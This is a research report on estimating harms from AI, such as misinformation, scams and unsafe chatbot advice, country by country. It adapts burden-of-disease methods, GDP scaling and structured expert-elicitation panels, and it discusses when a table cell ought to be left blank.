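Some researchers think people overestimate the harm from AI misinformation. AI can produce any number of false articles, but people have limited attention and mostly don't go looking for them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. On this view, a larger supply of misinformation has little effect unless demand for it grows.

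The US midterm elections of 2026 offer some support. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. James Talarico won his Senate race in Texas, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026).

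These outcomes are stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a small one. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and polls can be off by four points for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI advertisements had moved one voter in a hundred towards the Republicans, the results could have looked much the same. PolitiFact also quotes a communication researcher who expects candidates to spend more time answering false narratives, an effect that polls would not measure.

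The Facebook study supports a stronger objection. Users saw the headline about the doctor without seeking out vaccine scepticism, because an ordinary newspaper published it and it appeared in their feeds. Low demand for outright falsehoods may therefore offer little protection against misleading content from sources that people already follow. If news outlets or search engines used AI to write misleading summaries, they would already have the audience that influence operations struggle to reach.

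People also ask chatbots questions because they want correct answers, so nobody has to persuade them to pay attention. Bode and Groome cite a survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, which would be roughly 20 million people. They also describe an audit by Kevin Greene at Princeton, in which accuracy was mostly about 92–95% for answers about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. If each of the 20 million had asked one such question, between 1 and 1.6 million would have received a wrong answer, though most probably asked about something else and some would have checked.

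Costs suggest a more modest effect on supply. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that chatbots cost $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. On this estimate, AI would make persuasion cheaper, but by far less than one might expect from the near-zero cost of writing the messages.

The sceptics seem right that AI has not caused mass persuasion in the United States so far, and that counting deepfakes or false articles is a poor way to measure harm. Their argument is weaker for false answers to questions people were already asking, and for small groups who repeatedly see the same misleading content. It could also weaken as people rely more on chatbots for news, which would increase exposure even if the chatbots became no more persuasive.

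### Countries and languages without studies

Most of this evidence comes from a few countries. The Facebook study and the eight-week experiment cover only the United States, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested arguments about British policy. In another experiment, a six-minute conversation with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to a summary by AEI, an American think tank, the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. If effects differ that much between three wealthy democracies, the American figure is a poor guide to effects in Kenya or Indonesia.

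Language affects both factors in the calculation. In Greene's audit, chatbots answered election questions less accurately in Spanish than in English or Chinese, and the language of the question also affected whether Google displayed an AI summary. None of these experiments measured persuasion in Swahili or Hindi, though AI content has reached voters in countries the experiments didn't cover. NPR (2024) describes AI-generated memes in India and a video in which an AI version of Indonesia's late dictator Suharto endorsed a party's candidates, but such examples don't show how many votes the content changed.

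Exposure may be even harder to measure in these places. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns in India and Brazil heavily use messaging apps such as WhatsApp, where private messages have no public view counts like those Facebook supplied for its links. A statistical office could instead ask a random sample of people to donate the political messages they receive for a few weeks before an election, although people who forward a lot of misinformation might be the least willing to take part. The office could then test the most common messages in an experiment in the same language.

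## Estimating for countries without data

Most of the evidence on fraud, unsafe advice and misinformation comes from a few countries, so most rows of the ministry's table would have empty cells. The burden study has the same problem with deaths. In 2019, registers captured 15% of deaths in WHO's African Region, and about 4% had a usable recorded cause, according to *Assessing the policy utility of routine mortality statistics*. In the European Region, the figures were 99% and 82%. The burden study still publishes results for 204 countries and territories, so it has to predict many of them.

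### How the burden study fills gaps

*Global estimates of country health indicators* (AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan, 2017) describes three ways to produce an estimate. Researchers can calculate a figure directly from a survey or register, adjust it for a known bias, or predict it where data are missing. Predicting a figure for a country with no data at all is called "farcasting".

The study estimates illness for the world first, then for regions, and then for countries. The estimate at each level is the starting assumption for the level below (Hrzic, Wyper and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping morbidity data and identifying data gaps for EU countries*). For example, where Norwegian data are missing, the estimates draw partly on data from other Nordic countries and Western Europe, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Local data move the estimate away from the starting assumption, and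 more precise data move it further. A simplified version of the calculation weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error.

Estimate = (regional figure × its precision + local figure × its precision) ÷ sum of the two precisions

Suppose data from neighbouring countries suggest that 30 in every 1,000 adults lose money to scams each year, with a standard error of 10.

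| Local evidence | Estimate per 1,000 adults | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 to 50 |
| A small survey that finds 50, with a standard error of 10 | 40 | 26 to 54 |
| A large survey that finds 50, with a standard error of 2 | 49 | 45 to 53 |

With the small survey, the published estimate would be 40 even though the country's own survey found 50. The lower figure may well be more accurate, but a minister would have trouble explaining it. AbouZahr and colleagues report that officials often complain about adjustments they cannot follow.

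The burden study also borrows from neighbouring years. *Prevalence of sexual violence against children and age at first exposure* describes a model with three stages, which would work roughly like this for scams:

1. A regression makes a first prediction, such as 20 victims per 1,000 adults.
2. The model checks how far the regression missed in nearby places and years that do have data. If the true rates there were typically 5 higher, it raises the prediction to about 25.
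3. A further regression fits the result to any local data and widens the uncertainty interval where there are none.

To estimate deaths by cause, the study tries many combinations of predictors, a method that Foreman, Lozano and colleagues (2012) set out in *Modeling causes of death*. *Global, regional, and national mortality due to unintentional carbon monoxide poisoning, 2000–2021* considered seven predictors, including education, alcohol consumption and access to health care. Only average temperature and income appeared in every model. The estimate for a country without death records therefore depends heavily on these two predictors, and might change little even if the government removed every faulty heater.

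These methods can fail where data are very sparse. The model for sexual violence sometimes followed a few data points too closely and produced implausible trends, so the researchers added a step to smooth them. Bhutta (2025), in *Global Burden of Disease 2023*, points to estimates of the harm from poor child growth that are several times lower in Yemen and Sudan than in neighbouring Somalia and Ethiopia. Other estimates of child undernutrition show no such gap.

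### When a prediction passes for a measurement

WHO used to print doubtful figures in italics in its statistical yearbooks and leave a blank where a country had no acceptable data. AbouZahr and colleagues note that WHO's current reports contain few blanks and that readers can't easily tell whether a number was measured or estimated. Byass and colleagues, in *Reflections on the Global Burden of Disease 2010 Estimates*, warn that "estimates are estimates, and not measurements".

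Even estimates for wealthy countries depend on predictions. Hrzic and colleagues checked whether the burden study had at least one source on illness for each combination of disease, year and age in the 27 EU countries. It did for 60.4% of combinations in Sweden and 24.1% in Bulgaria. Across the EU, coverage was only 15.9% for musculoskeletal disorders, a leading cause of ill health.

A predicted figure is especially misleading when a government wants to know whether a policy worked. Suppose Kenya required phone companies to block cloned-voice calls. A model that predicted Kenyan fraud from income and neighbouring countries would produce the same figure whether or not the law had any effect. Researchers also couldn't use the predicted figures to test whether richer countries lose more to fraud, because the model used income to calculate them.

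Critics also argue that predictions weaken the case for collecting data. Modelling from a central office is far cheaper than building a register, and *Metric partnerships* observes that investment in registers and local skills is much less common. In the EU, the coverage that Hrzic and colleagues measured fell from over 60% around 2010 to about 10% in the early 2020s, while the burden study moved towards more frequent updates. Estimates can therefore keep appearing while the data behind them become thinner. They didn't necessarily cause the fall in coverage, part of which may reflect delays before new data become available.

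*The World Health Organization and global health estimates* argues that health agencies need comparable and complete statistics to set priorities, and that models are often the only way to get them. If a country's cell is left blank, readers may treat it as zero. Estimates can also encourage data collection. AbouZahr and colleagues describe officials in Chile, South Africa and Iran who used poor rankings to push politicians into improving data and health programmes. Most countries learned to produce their own HIV estimates at regional workshops, and their data improved, though this took many years and many millions of dollars.

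The reply is fairly convincing for diseases, where researchers can learn from dozens of countries with good records. It is much weaker for AI harm, because hardly any countries have such records. A model based on one American survey and one British one can't show how fraud varies with income, language or policing.

### Reporting rules and data ratings

To make such estimates easier to judge, WHO convened a working group that produced the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER). *Improving reporting of health estimates* (Stevens, Hogan and Boerma, 2016) explains why the guidelines were needed. For more than half of 35 health indicators, fewer than 75% of countries had data, yet for many of these indicators agencies published figures even for countries without data.

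GATHER is a checklist of 18 items. Researchers must describe every data source, including whom it covers and when it was collected, and share the data where the law allows. They must explain each step of the analysis, say how others can get the code, and state which kinds of uncertainty they included. If they update an earlier estimate, they must give the reasons for any change. They must also describe the limitations in language that non-specialists can understand.

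*Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* stresses that following the checklist shows only that readers have the information they need to judge an estimate, not that the estimate is accurate. The GovAI cybercrime study would do fairly well on the checklist, since it publishes its inputs, a spreadsheet and a long list of limitations. But its text gives the 90% confidence interval without showing the calculation.

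The burden study also rates each country's death records from zero to five stars. The rating depends on how many deaths the records cover and how many of those have a usable cause. In *Public health utility of cause of death data*, Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) call the unusable entries "garbage codes". Sepsis is one example, because it could have followed malaria, diabetes or a car crash.

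Share of deaths with good records = share recorded × (1 − share of those with garbage codes)

If a country records 80% of its deaths and a quarter of those records have garbage codes, the share of all deaths with a usable recorded cause is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. In the 2016 round, 25 countries received five stars for data quality and 27 received none, according to *Global, regional, and national age-sex specific mortality for 264 causes of death*.

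The ministry could use a simpler system that marks each cell as measured, adjusted or predicted. Readers could then avoid comparing two predicted cells too closely. *The burden of inflammatory bowel disease in Asia (1990–2023)* similarly advises using the rankings of countries such as Afghanistan and Cambodia for broad comparisons but not for detecting small differences.

### Scaling cybercrime by GDP

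The GovAI study by Lukosiute and colleagues filled its gaps with one predictor, GDP. It started from a British government survey to estimate the losses of businesses and institutions:

1. In the survey, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those suffered a harmful outcome. Their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, that is about $726 each.
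2. Multiplying by 3 to allow for other incidents gives about $2,180.
3. Multiplying by 1.4 million British businesses with employees gives about $3 billion.
4. Multiplying by 1.8 to include the public sector gives about $5.5 billion.
5. World GDP is about 32 times British GDP, which brings the total to about $176 billion. The study rounds this to $200 billion.

The estimate for individuals uses the same last step. It multiplies American losses by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to American GDP.

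The British government cautions against extrapolating its cost figures. Fewer than 80 large businesses supplied them, so the average could depend on whether the sample included one very large employer. The last step assumes that every country loses the same share of its GDP, roughly 0.2% for businesses and institutions. If the ministry filled its table this way, the fraud column would show only the relative sizes of the countries' economies.

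This is less of a problem for a world total, which is what the GovAI team wanted. Wealthy countries produce most of the world's GDP, so a large error for a poor country barely changes the total, though it could make that country's own row useless.

The study's inputs imply that the average American adult loses about $204 a year. In a country with a tenth of American income per head, scaling by GDP would put the loss at about $20. The loss would be about $65 if it rose with the square root of income, and about $6 if it rose with income to the power of 1.5.

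Several things could push a country away from the GDP line:

- **Digital payments:** Kenyans use mobile money widely despite low incomes, so fraudsters may have more opportunities there than GDP suggests.
- **Policing:** Lukosiute and colleagues cite the security company Kaspersky, which found less ransomware in Russia and nearby countries than the global average. Many of the gangs are probably based there and may avoid local victims.
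- **Language:** Gangs around the world can write to victims in English, but few can do so in Norwegian. AI translation may be removing this protection, in which case a pattern measured before chatbots would underestimate Norway's losses.
- **Scam centres:** Gangs in Southeast Asia hold workers from China, India and Africa, and probably choose victims whose languages those workers speak. A country's losses may therefore depend on whom the gangs have captured.

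### One country, three totals

Scaling by population or by number of internet users, instead of by GDP, is also reasonable. Suppose a survey finds that people in a reference country lose $1.8 billion a year to scams. The country has a GDP of $1,000 billion, 20 million residents and 18 million internet users. The loss is 0.18% of GDP, $90 per resident or $100 per internet user. The table shows the losses estimated from each rate for two other invented countries.

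| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| Residents | 5 million | 50 million |
| Internet users | 5 million | 20 million |
| Losses scaled by GDP | $900 million | $180 million |
| Losses scaled by population | $450 million | $4,500 million |
| Losses scaled by internet users | $500 million | $2,000 million |

Country B's estimated losses depend on the measure used for scaling. Scaling by GDP makes them a fifth of country A's, while scaling by population makes them ten times as large. The ranking can also change when losses are divided by population. Scaling by internet users would give country B a higher total than country A but a lower loss per resident, $40 compared with $100.

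Scaling by population is probably the worst choice here, because it implies that people in country B lose 4.5% of their average income to scams, compared with 0.18% in the reference country. Combining internet users with income per head seems more sensible, but it gives country B only $80 million, less than any figure in the table. Without a survey in a country like B, nobody can tell which estimate is closest to the true loss. The ministry should show the whole range or leave the cell blank.

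### Which country a harm belongs to

Even a perfectly measured loss can be recorded under the wrong country. For example, a gang in Cambodia might clone the voice of a Norwegian pensioner's grandson and take $10,000 from her. The gang could be using a tool that an American company developed and runs on servers in Ireland.

| Rule | Country that receives the $10,000 | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Where the victim lives | Norway | Measuring what each population lost |
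| Where the offender is | Cambodia | Planning police work |
| Where the developer built the system | United States | Regulating developers |
| Where the company deployed the system | Ireland, Cambodia or Norway | Regulating services |

The country of deployment is ambiguous because the software ran in Ireland, the gang used it in Cambodia and the pensioner heard the result in Norway. If countries chose different rules, a world total could include the same $10,000 several times or leave it out. For example, neither Norway nor Cambodia would count the loss if Norway assigned it to the offender's country and Cambodia assigned it to the victim's.

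Counting losses where the offender is, rather than where the victim lives, can shift very large sums between countries. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that criminal networks using scam centres in Southeast Asia take $27.4–36.5 billion a year. This method would assign all of that to the region, although many victims live elsewhere.

The ministry's table should assign harms mainly by where the victim lives, for the same reason that it should list the lost traffic of Turkish news outlets under Turkey. This rule also works for harms without an offender. Parikh and colleagues note that the World Bank uses AI to estimate poverty where data are scarce, and that these estimates help decide which areas receive support. If a model wrongly classed a poor district as well off, the developer, the funder and the government might be in three different countries, but the families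 who lost support would all live in one.

Assigning losses by the victim's residence still leaves some cases to settle. About 15% of the complaints the FBI received in 2024 gave an address outside the United States, so the ministry would have to move those losses to other countries' rows. If the pensioner's bank refunds her, the loss passes to the bank, which may have foreign owners. Counting the loss in Norway and recording the refund separately would be simplest.

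### Making the figures comparable

Once every country counts the same kind of case under the same residence rule, its figures still need three adjustments.

Each country needs its own underreporting multiplier. With a shared multiplier, two countries whose police each record 1,000 victims would appear to have the same number of victims, even if 14% of victims report in one and 5% in the other.

A country's age mix also affects its overall rate. Suppose scams catch 2% of people over 60 and 1% of younger adults in both countries. If 30% of adults are over 60 in one country and 5% in the other, the overall rates are 1.3% and 1.05%. Applying each country's age-specific rates to one standard population would remove this difference. The ministry should publish both rates, because the unadjusted rate shows how much harm occurred and the adjusted one shows whether people of the same age face the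 same risk.

Estimates also need to convert losses at purchasing-power rates, which account for price differences between countries. If prices in a country are 40% of the American level, a victim who loses $100 at the market exchange rate loses as much buying power as someone who loses $250 in the United States. The GovAI study scales by GDP at market exchange rates, so switching to purchasing-power GDP would assign a larger share of the world's losses to poorer countries.

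### A small survey in a few countries

Lukosiute and colleagues call for more frequent victim surveys with matching questions in several countries. A full survey in every country would be expensive, but a short module added to existing household surveys could answer many of the questions above.

| Question | What the answer supplies |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tricked you out of money in the past 12 months, and how? | Victims, under one definition |
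| How much did you lose after refunds? | Losses |
| Whom did you tell? | The country's own reporting rate |
| How many such attempts did you notice? | Exposure |
| Do you think the fraudster used AI, and why? | A rough AI-involved share |
| Have you acted on a chatbot's health advice, and what would you have done without it? | Exposure to unsafe advice, and the counterfactual |

International health surveys offer a model because they have long asked households in many low- and middle-income countries similar questions. But Bhutta notes that the United States has stopped supporting one of the main programmes, the Demographic and Health Surveys, so a survey module on AI harm might need a different host. Some low-income countries also keep good records. Bhutta gives the example of Kyrgyzstan, which has a complete national birth registry and a GDP per head of around $1,200.

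A random sample of 5,000 adults would be enough for a rough comparison. If 5% had lost money to a scam, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.4% to 5.6%, and researchers could reliably distinguish that country from one where 7% had. Estimates of average losses would be much less certain.

The choice of countries matters as much as the size of the samples. Surveying twelve wealthy English-speaking countries would reveal little about Kenya. If the twelve instead differed in income, language and use of digital payments, researchers could test their predictions by estimating one country's result from the other eleven and comparing the estimate with the actual result. They could try GDP, population and internet users in turn to see which gave the closest estimate. Twelve countries would support only one or two predictors at a time, but the size of the prediction errors would show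 how wide the uncertainty intervals should be for unsurveyed countries.

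## Expert judgement where no data exist

A survey can measure how much people lost to scams, but not how much of the loss AI caused. The ministry could ask experts to estimate that share. WHO used experts in the same way when it wanted to know how much illness comes from food. Many of the germs involved also spread through water, animals or other people, and most countries had no studies showing how many cases came by each route.

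### How WHO divided illness among its sources

For *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016) approached 299 potential experts, and 72 completed the work. They sat on 19 panels of 6 to 15 people, one for each of 18 germs and parasites and one for lead. For up to 14 groups of countries, the experts estimated what percentage of cases came from food, water, soil, animals or other people. They gave a best estimate for each percentage and a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. They had four weeks and could consult any source.

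The combined estimates were often very uncertain.

| Illness and countries | Share from food | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Campylobacter, low-mortality Europe | 76% | 44–93% |
| Campylobacter, high-mortality South-East Asia | 51% | 3–79% |
| Shigella, low-mortality Europe | 7% | 0–46% |
| Cholera, low-mortality Americas | 30% | 1–95% |
| Hepatitis A, low-mortality Europe | 42% | 2–75% |

The interval for cholera is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Hald and colleagues attribute the wide intervals mainly to a lack of hard evidence, though some panels were small and some experts disagreed. For hepatitis A, separate studies in the Netherlands, Greece, the United States and Australia had put food's share at 6–12%. Three of the panel's six experts gave similar figures and the other three gave much higher ones. The interval includes the national figures, but a reader who looked only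 at the 42% estimate would probably be badly misled.

Similar estimates for different regions can also mislead. The panel estimated that food accounted for 20% or 21% of the transmission of one tapeworm, *Echinococcus granulosus*, in all 14 groups of countries. The parasite may spread the same way everywhere, or the experts may have had no basis for telling the regions apart. If a panel attributed the same share of fraud to AI in Kenya and Norway, the ministry would not know which of these explanations applied.

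WHO has since repeated the exercise. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,463 assessments by 146 experts, covering 29 hazards and 17 groups of countries. Each panel needed at least four experts. If a group of countries had fewer, the researchers borrowed assessments from the same region, then from countries with similar incomes, and finally from the whole world. Every country in a group received the same share.

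The definition of foodborne illness changed slightly between rounds. Panels in the first round counted whatever people swallowed with their food, including germs that got onto it in the kitchen, while those in the second counted only contamination present before the food reached the kitchen. A panel on AI would need an equally exact rule for which scams count as involving AI.

These judgements now support a full burden-of-disease estimate. In *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*, Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2026) estimate that 42 hazards caused 2.56 billion illnesses in 2021, of which 866 million came from food. The foodborne illnesses accounted for 57.1 million DALYs (uncertainty interval 39.4 to 81.1 million). The total number of illnesses came from data and models, while food's share came mostly from expert judgement. An account of AI harm could do the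 same, using surveys to measure total fraud and an expert panel to estimate AI's share.

However, the panel would need a different kind of question. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, a study of WHO's first round, notes that the method assumes the routes are mutually exclusive, so their shares add up to 100%. But a scam can depend on both a cloned voice and a careless bank, and experts asked to divide scams between the two would have to split cases that belong to both. It would be better to ask them a counterfactual question: "Of every $100 that residents lost to scams last year, how much would they have kept if fraudsters had not had AI?"

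### Three ways to run a panel

The simplest way to use experts is to put them in a room and ask for a number, but the most senior or talkative person may then decide the answer. Structured expert elicitation is meant to prevent this, and three procedures are common.

**Delphi** relies on anonymous rounds:

1. Each expert answers the questions privately and gives reasons.
2. The organisers show everyone the anonymous answers and reasons.
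3. The experts revise their answers if they wish, and the organisers may repeat the cycle.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague. They may still move their answers towards the middle of the group's range without having learned anything, so agreement after three rounds doesn't show that the answer is right.

**The IDEA protocol** takes its name from its four steps:

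1. *Investigate:* each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and says how likely the truth is to lie between the first two.
2. *Discuss:* the group sees all the estimates without names and talks about the evidence and the wording.
3. *Estimate:* each expert privately gives a second set of figures.
4. *Aggregate:* the organisers combine these figures mathematically, often with a simple average.

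The discussion is meant to remove disagreements that come from experts reading a question differently. That could be valuable when estimating harm from AI, because one expert might estimate the share of scams that involved AI while another estimated the share that AI caused. The experts do not have to agree with one another.

**Cooke's method**, also called the Classical Model, tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. WHO used it in both rounds.

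1. The experts answer calibration questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. One of WHO's questions asked for the rate of Campylobacter infections that EU countries would report for 2012. In the first round, experts answered 10 to 12 such questions by telephone without looking anything up.
2. The organisers score each expert's accuracy. If the 90% ranges are sound, about 5% of true answers should fall below them, 5% above them, and 45% on each side of the best estimate within them. The score is roughly the chance that an expert with perfect ranges would miss this pattern by at least as much.
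3. They also score how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could be right every time by giving enormous ones.
4. They multiply the two scores and scale the results so that the weights add up to 1. Experts below a chosen accuracy cut-off get no weight.
5. They use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

Suppose three experts each answer ten calibration questions, then estimate the share of a country's scam losses that AI caused. The figures in this example are invented, except the accuracy scores, which are calculated from where the true answers fell.

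| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the range | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Within it, below the best estimate | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Within it, above the best estimate | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Above the range | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy score | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Narrowness score | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Weight | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| Estimate of AI's share | 10% | 15% | 50% |

The average is 25% with equal weights and about 13% with performance weights, or 12% if the cut-off excludes expert C. (The real method combines each expert's whole range of values, but averaging the best estimates shows the principle.) If residents lost $1 billion, switching from equal to performance weights would reduce the loss attributed to AI from $250 million to about $130 million.

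Performance weights are not obviously better than equal weights. Hald and colleagues found that equal weights tended to be more accurate on the calibration questions, while performance weights gave much narrower ranges. Performance weights had the better combined score in 62% of cases. Ten questions are also a short test, since even an expert whose 90% ranges were perfectly calibrated would miss at least two about a quarter of the time.

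The case for testing experts at all is stronger. Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022), in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, used the same method for three African countries and found that individual experts tended to be overconfident. Without calibration questions, their narrow ranges would have seemed well informed. A panel on AI harm would benefit from combining IDEA's discussion with Cooke's test and publishing both the equally weighted and the performance-weighted results.

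### What 272 experts said about AI risk

The largest recent panel on AI harm used the Delphi method. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 types of risk. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

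For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for the following five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
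| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false or misleading information. Assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

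Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The panel members answered no calibration questions, so nobody knows whether 10% of the events they give a 10% chance actually happen. In earlier forecasting research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

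The severity scale makes the results harder to interpret. During testing, the team raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the harms already exceeded $10 billion a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion fits no level. It is also unclear whether panellists added up losses over the five years. If they did, $20 billion a year in ordinary AI scams would count as a catastrophe. The scale also treats a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally severe.

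In a comment that the study reproduces, one panellist raised the more basic question of whether "harm" meant all the harm from an AI system or only the difference from a world without it. The panellist's example was a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant, and some of them die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover. Two experts could agree on every fact in this case and still rate its severity differently. A discussion step like IDEA's might have settled the meaning of "harm" before anyone gave a number.

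The results seem useful for helping to set priorities among risks, which was the study's aim, but the ranking depends on the question the experts were asked. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to bad chatbot advice, ranked 20th by severity but 8th when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns.

### Estimating last year's harm

None of these probabilities could go into the ministry's table, which needs the harm that actually happened in each country. The panel judged future harm for the world as a whole. A 10% chance of a million deaths within five years, for example, averages 20,000 expected deaths a year, even if AI killed nobody last year.

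Last year's harm should be easier for experts to estimate than harm over the next five years. They wouldn't have to guess what future models could do or how governments would respond, and they could study complaints, surveys and court cases. Later evidence could also prove them wrong. If a panel attributed 15% of Norway's scam losses to AI and investigators then found AI in only 5%, the panel's figure would be too high, provided the investigators could tell when fraudsters had used AI.

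The panel's task would be easier still if the ministry divided it in two. Experts could estimate the share of successful scams that involved AI and, separately, how much AI raises an attempt's chance of success. Miettinen's formula would then give the share that AI caused, at least if AI didn't change the number of attempts. Researchers could later measure each part, and disagreement about one of them would show where a study was most needed.

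### Where calibration questions could come from

Cooke's method needs questions with firm answers, and there are none about how much harm AI has caused. WHO had the same difficulty with foodborne disease, so it asked experts about related facts, such as the share of a region's vegetables that came from abroad. The second round had 41 calibration questions, with 13 for each combination of hazard and country group (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*). The team tailored many of the questions to the region.

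A panel on AI harm could use several kinds.

| Source | Possible question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures due soon | What share of complaints in the FBI's report on 2026 will mention AI? | Tests knowledge of what victims report |
| Surveys not yet published | What share of adults in Kenya asked a chatbot about their health last month? | Covers exposure only |
| Cases the police have investigated | In how many of these 100 scams did the fraudsters use a synthetic voice? | Doesn't show whether the voice made a difference |
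| Experiments not yet published | How much more often did people respond to the AI-written messages? | Few such experiments exist, mostly in rich countries |

Experiments come closest to measuring what AI causes, so as many of the test questions as possible should probably come from them. The Sichuan hospital trial would have been a good source before its results came out, because few people would have guessed that using a chatbot cut prescriptions by 27 percentage points. The test is better at exposing overconfidence than at finding the person who knows the answer, because an expert who does well on all four kinds of question could still misjudge AI's share of fraud, just as someone who knows about vegetable imports could misjudge how Shigella spreads.

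The ministry could also use language models as panellists, which would cost very little. A model could answer hundreds of calibration questions, so luck would affect its score much less than if it answered only ten. But the questions would have to be about figures not yet published, because older answers may be in the model's training data. Nane and colleagues used only questions whose answers already existed, so their set would be a poor test of a model. Repeated runs of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so 20 simulated experts could provide little more than one opinion. Models would be most useful for collecting evidence for the human panel, or as one more member with a weight that depends on its score.

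### Who sits on the panel

In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 211 of the 272 experts gave their region.

| Where the experts were | Share of the 211 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| North America or Europe | 79% | 167 |
| Asia | 8% | 17 |
| Oceania | 7% | 15 |
| Middle East | 3% | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1% | 3 |
| Africa | 1% | 2 |
| Elsewhere | Under 1% | 1 |

WHO requires at least four experts per panel, so this group couldn't produce separate estimates for Africa or Latin America. Asia might also fall short on some risks. If the 34 people who rated environmental harm had the same regional mix as the whole group, about three would be from Asia. WHO's fallback would fill Kenya's row with the opinions of people who mostly live in North America and Europe, without marking it as different from the other rows.

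Experts can be right about a region they don't live in. When the hepatitis A panel split in two, where the experts lived didn't explain the split. But experts who live in similar places may share mistaken assumptions. Across several germs, WHO's first panels thought food mattered less as a source of infection in poorer regions than in richer ones. Hald and colleagues took some confidence from this pattern because partly different experts had produced it independently. It also fits what is known about access to clean water. The experts could still have reached it by applying one general belief to every germ.

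Calibration questions about Kenya could help identify which panellists understand the country, wherever they live. The ministry should also recruit more widely. WHO's first round accepted experts without long publication lists, because choosing by publications alone would have excluded field workers and food-safety staff in developing countries. For AI fraud in Kenya, the equivalent experts might be police officers and people who handle complaints about mobile money.

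WHO's second round excluded anyone employed in commerce or industry. That rule protects a panel from obvious conflicts of interest, but for AI it would also exclude the people with the best data. One solution would be to let AI companies, banks and phone companies present evidence during the discussion without giving estimates themselves.

### When to leave a cell blank

A panel can always produce a number, so the ministry needs a rule for when not to publish it. Mengesha and colleagues treat an expert's plausible range as their lowest tier of evidence, and abstain when its highest value is more than 100 times its lowest. Their count of people harmed by deepfake investment scams in 2025, from 23 to 970,166, far exceeds that limit. The invented example of deaths from AI vaccine misinformation, with a range of 0.3 to 34, is just over it.

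One objection to leaving a cell blank, as with health statistics, is that readers may treat it as zero, and anyone who adds up a row does. If a country lost $100 million to AI fraud and its misinformation cell is empty, a total of $100 million assumes that misinformation did no damage. A government might also neglect a harm because there was no figure for it, and the harms with the widest ranges of estimates aren't necessarily the smallest.

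The rule can also reward overconfidence. An expert who gives a range of 10 to 50 deaths gets a figure into the table, while a more honest colleague who gives 1 to 200 does not. The rule also works badly for shares close to zero. If a panel thinks AI caused between 0.1% and 20% of a country's fraud, the highest value is 200 times the lowest, so the cell would stay empty, even though the ministry could have learned from the range that AI probably wasn't behind most of the fraud. WHO's estimate that between 0% and 46% of Shigella infections in low-mortality Europe come from food would fail for the same reason.

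Still, Mengesha and colleagues are right to withhold a single figure when the range is that wide. A best estimate of 3 deaths from a range of 0.3 to 34 would soon appear in rankings without its range. The ministry could print "not estimated" with the range beside it, keep the country out of any ranking for that harm, and write "at least" before any total that leaves the harm out. It should apply the rule only to ranges from experts who have passed a calibration test, so that nobody could get a figure into the table just by giving a narrow range. For shares, it could replace the factor of 100 with a limit on the width of the range, such as 30 percentage points. AI's share of fraud, with a range of 0.1% to 20%, would then qualify for a single figure, but WHO's cholera estimate, with a range of 1–95%, would not.

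## Adding up deaths, money and lost rights

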